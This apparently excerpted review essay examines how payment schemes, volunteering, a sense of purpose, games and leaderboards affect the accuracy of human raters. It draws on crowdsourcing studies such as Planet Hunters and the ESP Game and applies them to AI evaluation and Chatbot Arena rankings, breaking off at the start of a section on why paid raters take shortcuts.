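Since December 2010, volunteers on the website Planet Hunters have searched data from the Kepler space telescope for planets around distant stars. Kepler recorded the brightness of more than 160,000 stars about every half hour. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light for several hours, which is called a transit. Each volunteer looks at a graph of one star's brightness over about 35 days and marks any dips that might be transits. A planet the size of Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1%, and one the size of Earth by only 0.01%. Stars also flicker by themselves, so a transit can be hard to tell from noise. Volunteers have still found several planets that automated searches missed.

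Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, hired Mechanical Turk workers to do the same task. Nobody knows how many planets the real data contain, so the researchers used 250 graphs to which the Planet Hunters team had added up to six simulated transits each, along with 750 that had none. Volunteers had already marked all of these graphs. The researchers measured precision, the share of people's marks that fell on a transit, and recall, the share of transits that people marked. Someone who marks every wobble will have higher recall but lower precision than someone who marks only the obvious dips.

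The researchers paid some workers for each dip they marked, some for each graph they completed and some for each minute they worked. None of these payments depended on accuracy. A purely selfish worker would mark noise if paid per dip, rush if paid per graph and do almost nothing if paid per minute. To limit such behavior, the researchers required workers to spend at least five seconds on each graph, allowed no more than eight marks, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity.

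For a pilot, the researchers set the rates so that anyone who worked the way the volunteers did would earn $4.80 an hour under any of the schemes. But workers paid per graph went faster and earned $8.06 an hour. Those paid per dip marked an average of 1.96 dips per graph, compared with the volunteers' 1.25, and earned $10.99 an hour. Workers began comparing their earnings on discussion forums, where some wondered why others found the job so well paid. The researchers then cut the rates per graph and per dip and recruited 356 new workers, whose average earnings ranged from $4.80 to $5.58 an hour.

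| Who did the work | Precision | Recall | Dips marked per graph | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.656 | 0.518 | 1.25 | About 50 |
| Paid 1.97 cents per dip marked | 0.635 | 0.485 | 1.90 | 28 |
| Paid 3.31 cents per graph | 0.660 | 0.454 | 1.38 | 21 |
| Paid 8 cents per minute | 0.713 | 0.497 | 1.35 | 35 |

Volunteers found the most transits, but workers paid by the minute found nearly as many and made fewer false marks. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, a common way to combine the two, was 0.58 for volunteers, 0.59 for workers paid by the minute, 0.55 for those paid per dip and 0.54 for those paid per graph. By that measure, the method of payment made more difference than whether people were paid.

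Workers paid by the minute spent over 60% more time on each graph than those paid per graph, although they were inactive for more of the session (15%, compared with 10%). Their work cost about 4.6 cents per graph instead of 3.3. For 40% more money, the researchers got about 9% more of the transits and a smaller share of false marks.

Mao and colleagues suggest that when the data are ambiguous, people may unconsciously "see" more of whatever they are paid to find, so workers paid per dip may not have been cheating. The same could happen in red-teaming, where a tester who earns a fee for each failure may come to believe that borderline answers are failures.

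### The hardest graphs

The researchers measured each graph's difficulty by dividing its typical noise by the depth of the simulated dip. All groups generally did worse as the graphs got harder, but the volunteers' accuracy fell more slowly. Volunteers had significantly worse precision than workers paid per graph or per minute on the easiest graphs, but significantly better precision than workers paid per graph or per dip on the hardest ones. On the hardest graphs, volunteers and workers paid per dip found the most transits, while workers paid per graph found by far the fewest.

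This is the best evidence in the study that volunteers have an advantage, and hard cases often matter most in AI evaluation. But the advantage may come from experience rather than motivation. Many visitors to Planet Hunters come only once, but a core group of amateur astronomers discuss the data on a forum, and some write their own software to analyse it. The paid workers had only a short tutorial. A doctor who volunteers to check medical advice would have a similar advantage over a crowd worker, and would probably keep most of it if paid.

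The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers did not randomly assign people to paid or unpaid work. Volunteers used a different tutorial and a different tool for drawing boxes around the dips, and some also had to answer extra questions, so the 50 seconds they spent per graph doesn't show that they took more care. The researchers also used the volunteers' results to remove some especially confusing graphs, which may have made the volunteers look slightly better. The comparison between the pay schemes is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned workers to them.

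The researchers asked the paid workers why they stopped. Many had reached the limit of one hour or 200 graphs, or had been interrupted by a phone call or a pizza delivery. One said they would have continued if their lunch break had been longer. A surprising number stopped because they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some feared that the researchers would reject it, the same fear that seems to have made proofreaders more careful. Others didn't want to submit bad data, and a few returned the job without submitting it. Very few mentioned reaching a target for time or earnings.

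Workers have a reason to sound conscientious when they answer a survey from the people who are about to pay them. Still, giving up paid work out of worry about its quality would be surprising in people who care only about money. It also suggests that a company could lose some of its more careful raters if it never tells them how they are doing.

### A good cause for paid workers

Paid workers who care about the quality of their work might be more careful if they were told what it is for, and telling them would cost almost nothing. Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) tested this on Mechanical Turk in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance in Crowdsourcing Markets*. They asked workers to count malaria parasites in images of blood, and varied the pay and whether the work was for a non-profit organisation or a company. Higher pay got more work done but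 didn't improve accuracy, whereas working for the non-profit did. They found no sign that pay reduced workers' wish to help.

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, ran a larger experiment with a less encouraging result. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to click on the centre of every cell in medical images. The workers thought it was an ordinary job. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, and they could stop after any image.

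The researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups. They thanked the first group and explained that marking tumour cells would help cancer researchers, who had more images than they could label themselves. They told the second group only to mark "objects of interest". They gave the third group the same instructions as the second, but warned them that their work would be discarded and let them leave at that point.

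| What workers were told | Completed at least one image | Completed five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were helping cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| Nothing about the purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Their work would be discarded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

Telling workers that the task had a good purpose led more of them to start and keep going, but it had much less effect on accuracy. The last column of the table averages accuracy across workers, so people who did one image count as much as people who did twenty. When Chandler and Kapelner gave every image equal weight and allowed for differences between the countries, workers who knew the purpose were only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than those told nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

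Knowing the purpose may have helped so little partly because people got sloppier as they went on. Accuracy was 14 points lower on images after the tenth, and those who knew the purpose did more images. But adjusting for this, and for differences such as age and time of day, raised the benefit only to 1.4 points. American workers gained about 4 points, which was on the edge of statistical significance, while Indian workers showed no gain.

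Telling workers that their labels would be discarded had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy by about 7 points. They may have taken less care because they realised nobody would check, rather than because the work felt pointless. In a survey at the end, they rated the task as no less meaningful than did workers who knew nothing about its purpose. The true effect may be larger than 7 points, since the workers who left after the warning would presumably have been less careful than those who stayed.

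The two experiments may disagree because they measured different skills. Deciding whether a smudge is a parasite takes judgment, while clicking the centre of a cell depends partly on a steady hand and a good mouse. One worker who knew the purpose apologised that their mouse was too sensitive to click accurately. Comparing chatbot answers is more like looking for parasites, so knowing the purpose of the work might help chatbot evaluators more than the tumour experiment suggests.

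Workers who thought they were helping cancer researchers earned $1.34 an hour, compared with $1.41 for those told nothing about the work's purpose, because they were willing to continue as the pay fell. A data company could similarly use a worthy cause to get more ratings for less money, without improving their quality.

### Volunteers who came out of curiosity

Judging photographs is closer to a preference comparison than looking for planets is, because there is no right answer. *Crowdsourcing for rating image aesthetic appeal* (Redi and Povoa, 2014) compared how well paid workers and volunteers did it. Povoa's master's thesis, *Evaluating the impact of digital filters on the aesthetic appeal of photographs* (2014), appears to describe the same experiment. People used a Facebook app to give one to five stars to each of four versions of a photograph, the original and three with Instagram-style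 filters. The paid workers came from Microworkers, a crowdsourcing site, and earned 30 cents for every 20 images. The volunteers were friends and acquaintances of the researcher or people who had come across the app on Facebook.

The volunteers were much more likely to give up. Of 414 volunteers who opened the app, 133 (32%) finished a first set of 20 images, compared with 172 of 258 paid workers (67%). Many left when the app asked for access to their Facebook profiles, and others left during the training. Povoa thinks that they came out of curiosity and that the app may not have matched their interests.

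Povoa then removed 27.8% of the remaining volunteers and 34.3% of the paid workers because they seemed unreliable. With groups of this size, the volunteers' small apparent advantage could easily be due to chance.

One check also gave paid workers more chances to fail, because they rated more photographs. At the end of each set, the app asked a simple question about the last photograph, and Povoa removed anyone who got more than one of these wrong, so only people who had rated at least two sets could fail. Paid workers gave about 95 ratings each on average and volunteers about 50, and 28 paid workers failed, compared with 11 volunteers. The other checks removed people who failed a question at the start, spent very uneven amounts of time on the images or gave every image the same score. They removed 26 of the 133 volunteers (about 20%) and 31 of the 172 paid workers (about 18%).

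So the volunteers who finished were probably no more careful than the paid workers, even though two-thirds of the volunteers had dropped out and those who stayed were presumably the keenest. Povoa also let paid workers return for more paid sets only if they passed the early checks. This incentive, which the volunteers lacked, may have made the paid workers more careful, much as the fear of rejection does.

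### Why people vote on chatbots for free

Millions of people now judge AI without pay on Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and can vote for one or call it a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It uses a version of the Bradley-Terry rule to turn the votes into a public ranking, which AI companies cite when they release new models.

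Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, point out that visitors come mainly for free access to the models. Nothing rewards a careful vote. Visitors lose no earnings by clicking at random, and they lack the interest in the result that keeps an amateur astronomer looking at graphs.

Some visitors to Arena vote out of altruism, because they want the public to know which models are good. They have a reason to read both answers, at least as long as they trust the ranking. Others are curious about which model wrote which answer, and they have to vote to find out. They don't have to read either answer first, so their votes may not reflect a judgment of the answers.

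Many visitors want help with a problem. This self-interest can make them careful, because someone about to run a piece of code wants to know whether it works. They also know what they meant by the question, while a hired rater has to guess. But once they have an answer they can use, they gain nothing by reading the other answer closely or voting. They may also be unable to judge the answers, especially if they asked because they didn't know the subject.

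### What careless votes do to a ranking

Zhao and colleagues estimated how much apathetic voters could change model rankings. They took about 55,000 real votes on 64 models, assumed they were all sincere, and replaced some with random votes. They followed three models. With 10% of the votes replaced, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed in 21st place.

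On average, random votes narrow the gaps between scores without changing the order. The models changed rank because each had few votes and a score close to those of many others. The three together appeared in fewer than 5,500 comparisons, so each one's share of wins could vary by a percentage point or so by luck alone. Llama-2-13b dropped two places when the researchers replaced 5% of the votes, then rose five places at 10%, as one would expect from chance. The result is a good reason not to trust small differences in rank, but it doesn't mean that apathetic voters can make a poor model look excellent.

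Nobody knows how many voters are apathetic. Zhao and colleagues chose 10% as an example, not as an estimate.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two specific votes out of 57,477 from Chatbot Arena (0.003%) would change which model came first. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th.

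Upsets like these have a large effect because the Bradley-Terry rule sets each model's score so that its predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, each win is only 0.05 more than predicted, while a loss is 0.95 less, so it takes 19 wins to make up for one loss. A random click therefore distorts the scores most when one model is much better than the other, although those are the easiest comparisons to get right.

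The 0.003% figure sounds worse than it is, because Huang and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the most influential votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The models that changed places were also two versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores. Rankings can be fragile even when careless voters are not the cause. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team in a basketball ranking.

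The winner was harder to change on MT-bench than on Chatbot Arena, probably mostly because of the choice of questions and models rather than the use of expert judges. Huang and colleagues had to remove 2.74% of the votes to change the winner on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges. With AI judges, the figure was 1.67% on MT-bench and only 0.018% on Chatbot Arena. MT-bench compared only six models, so the gaps between them were likely to be wider.

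### Why careless voters are hard to find

A site like Arena can't easily use the checks that companies use on paid raters. Visitors ask their own questions, so the site has no answer key and rarely has several people's votes on the same pair of answers. Even if several people did vote on the same pair, disagreement would not prove that someone was careless.

Zhao and colleagues showed this with four computer science students who were enthusiastic about the subject and had as much time as they wanted. The students compared answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on points like reasoning and style. Their agreement, corrected for chance (kappa), never exceeded 0.27 and was below zero in 5 of the 20 comparisons. A filter that removed people who disagreed with others would have removed these students too.

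The researchers suggest looking at each person's votes as a whole, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. This could work for regular visitors but not for someone who votes only twice. They also suggest asking voters to explain their choice, which would make some people think harder and put others off voting. A site that depends on unpaid visitors may not want to lose any, and losing the least interested would also change whose preferences it measures.

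Some voters may also try to push a particular model up the ranking. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, slanted votes moved all three models further than the same number of random votes. At the time of their paper, Arena's defences included bot-blocking software, daily vote limits and a search for unusual voting patterns. These defences are better at catching automated voting than at distinguishing careful voters from careless ones.

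### Free votes for a $100 million business

Arena has changed a lot since those studies. It became a company called LMArena in 2025, started selling evaluations to AI developers that September and dropped the "LM" from its name in January 2026. By the end of June it had annualised revenue of $100 million. That figure is based on customers' usage at the time. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the chief executive does not describe the income as recurring.

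Arena reports that its number of votes has grown from about 3 million in April 2025 to more than 82 million. With that many votes, random clicking should matter much less than it did in a sample of 55,000, at least for popular models. But more votes don't reduce the effect of shortcuts that voters share, such as choosing the longer answer.

Arena's *$100M in eight months* (2026) reports more than 700 million conversations, or about eight or nine for every vote. Some of those conversations probably didn't offer a choice between two answers, but many people who could vote probably don't. Someone with no opinion does less harm by not voting than by clicking at random, but the ranking then reflects the tastes of people who like to vote.

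The company compares voting to taking part in a democracy, which appeals to people's sense of public duty. But developers have not benefited equally from the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than 30%. They also found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model before one release, and that developers could choose which results to publish. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

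Choosing the best of many results can mislead even if every voter is careful. If a company tests 27 equally good versions, luck alone will put the highest score about two standard errors above their true score.

It is unclear whether any of this affects how people vote. The malaria experiment suggests that people work more carefully for a non-profit than for a company, so altruistic voters might lose interest as they learn that their votes support a profitable business. People who come for free access to the models have less reason to mind.

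OpenAssistant is a better example of altruism. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations to train a chatbot that anyone could use. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf et al., 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, nearly three per message. The project gave its data away, so contributors could see that they were not working for one company's benefit. It shows that volunteers will do long and tedious work for AI, including writing answers from scratch. We can't tell whether they did it more carefully than paid raters would have, because no paid group did the same work.

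Arena could test how much its visitors' motives matter by telling a random half of them what developers do with the votes. It could then occasionally show everyone a pair of answers in which one contains a planted error, such as a sum that doesn't add up. The site would have to tell visitors about the error afterwards so that nobody relied on a wrong answer. If the visitors who knew the purpose caught more errors, appealing to altruism would be a cheap way to get better votes. If they voted more often but caught no more errors, the result would match that of the tumour experiment.

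## Do games and leaderboards produce careful judgments?

People who would never rate things for a few cents or for a good cause may do it because they enjoy it. A game with a purpose produces useful labels as a by-product of play. Gamification adds points, badges, levels or leaderboards to a task that is not a game. Most of the evidence comes from labelling pictures, tweets and web pages. Only one of the studies below involved judging AI output, and its players compared AI-generated pictures.

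### Two strangers and a picture

The best-known game with a purpose is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish put online in August 2003. Their paper, *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, describes it as a way to label every picture on the web. The server pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same picture. They can't communicate or see each other's words. Each keeps typing words until both have typed the same one, and then they move on to the next picture. They have two and a half minutes to match on up to 15 pictures, with points for each match and a large bonus for all 15. They can skip a hard picture only if both choose to.

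The instructions are to "think like each other", not to describe the picture. But the picture is all the players have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type something that is in it. The matching word becomes a label for the picture and a taboo word that later pairs can't use for it. If "purse", "bag", "brown" and "handbag" are already taboo, the next pair has to look for something else. The game shows up to six taboo words, and it drops a picture when pair after pair gives up on it.

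Like any scheme that rewards agreement, the game is easy to exploit. Players could all agree to type "a" every time. To make this harder, the server starts games only every 30 seconds, so friends can't get paired by logging in together. It also doesn't pair players who share an internet address. If players suddenly began matching much faster, von Ahn and Dabbish would suspect a shared trick and could pair people with recordings of earlier players instead.

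In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. More than 80% of them played on more than one day, and 33 played over 1,000 games each.

Von Ahn and Dabbish checked the game's labels in three ways. They searched for pictures using ten random labels, such as "car" and "smiling", and every picture they found fitted its label. They asked 15 people to describe 20 pictures in six words each, and the three most common words for each picture were always among the game's labels. They also showed 15 other people six labels for each of 20 pictures. On average, these people said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and thought 0.1 had nothing to do with it.

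The pictures in the last two checks came from the first 1,023 to collect more than five labels. Players may have found these unusually easy to agree on, so the labels on other pictures may be somewhat worse.

### Why nobody types "oak"

A correct label can still add very little information. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) gives the example of a player who recognises an oak. The other player is much more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green", so there is no point in typing "oak".

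Suppose "tree" has a 60% chance of matching and "oak" has a 10% chance. If every match earns 100 points, "tree" is worth 60 points on average and "oak" is worth 10. In its own version of the game, Google tried to encourage specific words by awarding up to 150 points for them and as few as 50 for general ones. Even at those extremes, "tree" would be worth 30 points on average and "oak" only 15.

The labels that Robertson and colleagues examined had predictable faults. The label "man" also appeared on 81% of the pictures labelled "guy", and more than a tenth of all taboo words were colours.

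They then wrote a program that played without seeing the pictures. It looked at the taboo words and chose its next word with a simple formula:

chance of a word ∝ how common the word is × how often each taboo word comes before it

For a picture with the taboo words "car" and "suv", the program guessed "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck", which matched its partner's guess. Over 205 games with human partners, it matched its partner on 69% of all pictures and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. Von Ahn and Dabbish had introduced taboo words to force variety, but the words also helped the program guess.

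Robertson and colleagues measured how much each label adds by how surprising it is:

information in bits = −log₂(chance of the word)

A word with a 1 in 2 chance of appearing carries 1 bit of information, and one with a 1 in 1,024 chance carries 10. The first label on a picture carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth only 7.5, because the earlier labels made it easier to predict. Within a single turn, however, players' words became more informative, rising from 8.7 bits for the first word to 11.7 for the fifth and later words. Players could think of informative words, but their matches with the program usually came on their second or third word.

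The researchers suggested awarding points in proportion to the information in a word. They also suggested delaying obvious words, so that "frigate bird" could match at once but "black" would count only after ten seconds. They didn't test either idea on players.

Points for agreeing about chatbot answers would similarly discourage raters from reporting subtle errors. Red-teaming could make better use of the ESP Game's ideas, because a reviewer can confirm that a failure is real without waiting for a second tester to find it. To reward coverage, known failures could serve as the taboo words, and testers could earn more for the failures that were hardest to predict.

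### Peekaboom and Phrase Detectives

*Peekaboom*, by von Ahn, Liu and Blum, describes one of von Ahn's next games, which shows where things are in a picture. Thousands of people played it. One player, Boom, sees a picture and a word for something in it. The other, Peek, starts with a blank screen and has to guess the word as Boom uncovers the picture bit by bit. *Games with a Purpose* (von Ahn, 2006) points out that Boom scores best by uncovering only what Peek needs, so the uncovered areas show where the object is.

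In Peekaboom, one player reveals parts of an image, and both score when the other guesses the right word. The fastest way to get a partner to guess "dog" is usually to reveal the dog, which is also what the data should record. But the dog's face may be enough, and then the data will miss its tail. A similar game might help find errors in AI answers. One player would highlight as little of an answer as possible, and the other would have to work out what was wrong with it.

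In the reading game Phrase Detectives, players decide what a highlighted phrase refers to, for example which of several people "he" means. They first practise on texts that an expert has annotated, which gives each player an accuracy rating. When players disagree about a phrase, others vote on each interpretation. Players earn points when others agree with them.

Chamberlain, Kruschwitz and Poesio (2012), in *Motivations for Participation in Socially Networked Collective Intelligence Systems*, studied the game over a year on Facebook. It attracted 612 players, compared with more than 200,000 for the ESP Game by 2006. The top ten players produced 89% of the annotations.

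The game offered no prizes for its first five months. After that, the top ten scorers usually shared £110 a month, with £50 for the winner. The number of people who played each month didn't seem to rise, but players made many more annotations. Chamberlain and colleagues credited the prizes with every annotation above the earlier average of 4,699 a month. On that basis, an annotation cost 0.28 pence, or less than half a US cent. They put the price on Mechanical Turk at 1 to 10 cents.

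This probably overstates the effect of the prizes. By the same calculation, £110 bought about 19,000 extra annotations in August 2011 and well over 100,000 in October, so something besides money must have mattered. The figure also leaves out the cost of building the game and about £160 of advertising.

Chamberlain and colleagues counted annotations but did not report how many were correct. A few players made most of the annotations, so one careless player among them could spoil much of the data. Players also got extra points for agreeing with their Facebook friends, with whom they could easily share answers. The ESP Game paired strangers to prevent such sharing.

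### The same work with and without a game

To find out whether a game makes people more careful, researchers need to compare it with a plain version of the same work. *Quality through Flow and Immersion* (Eickhoff, Harris and colleagues, 2012) made this comparison with crowd workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. That task is closer to AI evaluation than naming objects is, because it takes reading and some discretion.

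In the plain version, workers saw a whole page with the search terms highlighted and earned 2 cents for each judgment. In the game, a keyword from the page slid down the screen while a box showed the sentence it came from. The player steered it into one of four bins, three marked with topics and one marked "other". Players scored points by agreeing with one another. A game had up to five rounds of ten keywords, each round faster than the last. Players earned 2 cents for the first round and nothing for the others.

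| | Plain task | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 40.1 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Accuracy of judgments before combining | 73% | 65% |
| Accuracy after combining all votes on a page | Not reported | 82% |
| Same answer when shown an item again | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Judgments classed as cheating | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| Cost per page | 6 cents | 0.04 cents |

Accuracy here means agreement with assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Single judgments from the game were worse than those from the plain task, but they were cheap enough for the researchers to combine about 32 per page. They didn't combine that many plain judgments. When they pooled the results of all the teams in a 2011 crowdsourcing competition that used the same pages, accuracy was 79%. So most of the game's final advantage probably came from the number of votes.

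The increasing speed made players much less accurate. Accuracy was 72% in the first round, almost the same as in the plain task, then fell to 67%, 62%, 60% and 54%, little better than chance. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the five rounds took only a few minutes. In an early version with no limit on rounds, players mainly tried to survive as the keywords fell faster.

The game was engaging. Four-fifths of players came back for another game, and players made 84% of the judgments without payment. The lower rate of cheating is harder to interpret. Eickhoff and colleagues counted people as cheats if at least two-thirds of their answers disagreed with the majority, so they would have missed a shortcut that most players shared. Workers also chose which version to do, and the game may have attracted more conscientious people. The game's low cost meant that workers earned an effective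 18 cents an hour, compared with $1.80 for the plain task.

Competing for money had a similar effect. In *Beyond monetary incentives*, Feyisetan and Simperl (2019) had groups of 100 crowd workers label the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. Each contest lasted just over six minutes, and a live leaderboard showed workers the rivals just above and below them. Depending on the contest, the top one, five or ten workers earned 10 cents each and the others earned nothing.

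Contestants spent about 4.7 seconds on each name. Workers in an earlier study, who had no time limit and were all paid for completing the task, spent 9.7 seconds. A larger share of the contestants' labels were wrong (lower precision), and they missed more names (lower recall). Because the groups came from different studies, differences between the workers may explain some of the gap in speed and accuracy.

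Increasing the number of prizes from one to ten raised the average number of labels per contest from 1,322 to 1,886, mostly because more people stayed active. It barely changed the time they spent on each name, so the clock probably affected their pace more than the chance of winning did. The scoring didn't encourage much care either. Workers got five times as many points for a tweet if they found the expected number of names, which is easier than finding the right ones. In early trials, the researchers tried deducting points and asking qualifying questions, but both drove workers away.

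Feyisetan and Simperl also describe their 2015 experiment on the same website, in which workers labelled pictures in a playful setting without a race. These workers were almost 10% more accurate than workers on an ordinary crowdsourcing site. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't prove that time pressure lowered accuracy, but the relevance game also suggests that it does. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes far more reading than finding a name in a tweet, so a race would probably reduce accuracy even more.

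### Cash prizes for reading lung scans

A leaderboard can reward accuracy instead of speed. *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-Line Segmentation* (Jin, Duggan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on DiagnosUs, a phone app where people compete for cash by labelling medical data. Players drew a line over each B-line they saw in frames from lung ultrasound videos. A B-line is a streak that can be a sign of fluid in the lungs.

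Five specialists had already marked 400 frames. The researchers used 200 of these as known cases and mixed them in with the rest, so they made up about one frame in three. Players couldn't tell which frames were known cases until they had answered. The app then showed them the specialists' lines and a score if the frame was a known case, and nothing if it wasn't.

The score compares two drawings by pairing up their lines:

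score = 2 × total similarity of the paired lines / number of lines in both drawings

Similarity is 1 for lines in the same place and falls to 0 as they move apart. If the experts drew two lines, and a player drew one perfectly but missed the other, the score would be 2 × 1 / 3, or 0.67. Players' scores on known cases decided their place on the leaderboard. Each contest had $100 in prizes for the top players who had completed at least 75 cases, which gave players a reason to take care over every frame rather than rush.

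In 60 hours, 214 people gave 21,154 opinions, including 13,939 on the 200 test frames. For each test frame, the researchers kept only the five opinions from players with the best recent scores. That left 1,000 opinions from 46 people. The researchers kept a line if more than half of the five players had drawn it in roughly the same place, and averaged the positions those players gave it.

The researchers compared the players' combined drawings with those of four experts at a time. The players scored 0.755 on average, while a single expert scored 0.643 against the other four. The players' line counts were also closer, with an average squared error of 0.239 compared with 0.308 for the single expert.

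This doesn't mean that the players were better than experts, because the study compared five players with one expert, and combining several drawings removes individual mistakes. Five experts together would probably beat one expert too. Individual players' scores rose with practice but only approached the average expert's. The players also learned during the contest how these particular experts draw lines, while the experts apparently had no such training in how the others draw. Three of the researchers work for the company that runs the app, and one of them is its chief executive.

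It is hard to tell which part of the design produced the good result:

- **Filtering** clearly played a large part, since the researchers discarded 93% of the opinions on the test frames.
- **Feedback** probably taught people the task. However, weak players may have dropped out early, which would make the average rise with practice even if nobody improved.
- **Prizes** may have made people more careful, but there was no group without them. Many people use the app to learn medicine and might have tried just as hard for nothing.
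- **Play** had no test of its own, because nobody did the same work without a leaderboard.

The prizes cost about 1 cent per opinion, or 20 cents per opinion the researchers used, not counting the experts' time. AI developers could copy most of this design for judgments that have right answers, such as whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe. They would have to pay experts to prepare cases with known answers, but they could use the same cases to train the players, select the best of them and award the prizes.

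### Comparing AI pictures to earn game money

Players of the mobile strategy game *Armchair Commander* can earn game currency by watching adverts. For *GameLabel-10K*, Zhou (2024) worked with the game's developer to let some players also earn it by comparing pairs of AI-generated pictures. They saw a written prompt with each pair and picked the picture that matched it better. Because this task is a preference comparison, the result applies to AI evaluation more directly than the other results do.

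Some of the pairs were golden questions, where one picture came from a completely different prompt. New players got mostly golden questions, and those who did well gradually got fewer. Players' earnings depended on their accuracy, and anyone who did badly went back permanently to watching adverts.

In three weeks, 188 players made more than 16,000 judgments. About 6,000 were on golden questions, which left slightly under 10,000 usable labels. Sixteen players did nearly half the work, and one judged over 2,000 pairs. Zhou estimates that the game lost about $8 in advertising income, or less than a tenth of a cent per label.

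The average player got 74% of the golden questions right. Accuracy averaged over labels was higher, at 83%, because the worst players were gone before they had contributed many labels. The difference is a selection effect, so it doesn't show that anyone became more careful.

Even 83% is low for such easy questions, since guessing gives 50%. If players always chose correctly when they read the prompt and guessed when they didn't, 83% accuracy would mean they guessed about a third of the time (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83). The real share of guesses may be smaller, because players also struggled with obscure names and art styles. But Zhou also suspects that many players didn't read the prompts properly, and proposes making them wait before they can answer.

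Zhou also tried letting players call a tie, but some chose it even when one picture was clearly better. Showing four pictures at once didn't work well either, because people on phones couldn't make out details such as warped hands.

A model trained on the players' favourite pictures followed instructions better, judging by Zhou's examples, but its pictures looked worse. The labels may not have caused this drop in image quality, because quality fell by a similar amount when Zhou trained the model on its own pictures without the labels.

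Although the players were in a game, judging was a job that paid in game money, so they had the same reason to skim as any paid rater. They probably also wanted to return to the war in the game. The experiment shows that such labels can be extremely cheap, but it provides little evidence about whether enjoyment makes people careful.

### Should fun replace pay?

*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers rely too much on money. It claims that pay and control gradually crowd out people's interest in the work, so companies raise pay and tighten control, and workers look for shortcuts. Splitting the work into tiny pieces makes this worse because people lose sight of its purpose. Workers can now hand the whole task to a chatbot, and the company may not notice.

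They contrast this with Wikipedia and Reddit, where people write a lot of valuable text without payment. They recommend that developers stop controlling each small task, build places where people want to contribute, and use outside rewards sparingly. They see games as promising because the designer sets the rules but people choose to play.

The pay experiments support only part of this argument. Santy and colleagues rely on the study of children who drew for a certificate, but those children already liked drawing, and most crowd workers have less interest to lose. Bonuses improved proofreading, and people paid by the minute to look for planets did about as well as volunteers. A fixed fee per item also makes skimming profitable from the first day, whether or not it reduces workers' interest.

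Santy and colleagues also define good data as data that people produce as they would in everyday life. This definition suits training a chatbot on conversation, and may suit some preference comparisons. It is less suitable for checking whether an answer is true or a model is safe, since few people look up every citation in everyday life.

They also write that they know of no lasting effort to collect machine learning data through games. The ESP Game and its successors eventually closed. ReCAPTCHA, which has people prove they are human by labelling text or pictures, has lasted much longer, but people do it because they have to and often find it annoying. Games and volunteer projects in other sciences have survived, including the protein-folding game Foldit, which has the advantage that a computer can easily check how good a player's solution is.

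Paid work also solved the ESP Game's problem with obvious labels. ImageNet, which helped start the current era of AI, has more than 14 million labelled pictures. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) describes how its creators searched the web for a word such as "violin" and paid Mechanical Turk workers to confirm which pictures contained one. Workers didn't have to guess what a stranger would say, so they had no reason to choose a vaguer word.

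More recent games have been smaller. Of the examples Santy and colleagues give, the closest to AI evaluation is *Human or Not*, a 2023 game by AI21 in which players guess whether they are chatting with a person or a machine. AI21 knows the answer, so it can score every guess without relying on agreement among players. But the game tests only whether a model can pass for a person, and a model that passes may still give bad advice.

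Santy and colleagues acknowledge that few machine-learning researchers have the skills to make a task enjoyable. They also worry that players will feel exploited if a company profits from their work, and that promising to pay them would spoil the fun. As a compromise, they suggest rewarding people afterwards without telling them in advance. This fits the drawing study, where a surprise certificate did no harm, but regular players would start to expect the money after a few surprises.

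## Why do paid raters take shortcuts, misreport or sabotage the work?

Raters may respond to a pay scheme by letting a chatbot do the work, reporting an opinion they don't hold or deliberately picking the worse answer. These behaviors need different remedies, but a company that sees only the raters' clicks may struggle to tell them apart. Higher pay might persuade a bored rater to read the answers, but it won't win over one who wants the model to fail.

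When paid raters take shortcuts, misreport or sabotage the work, they are usually trying to save effort, pass review, steer the model towards their own views, or protest. Each motive tends to leave different traces.

| Motive | What the rater does | Likely trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
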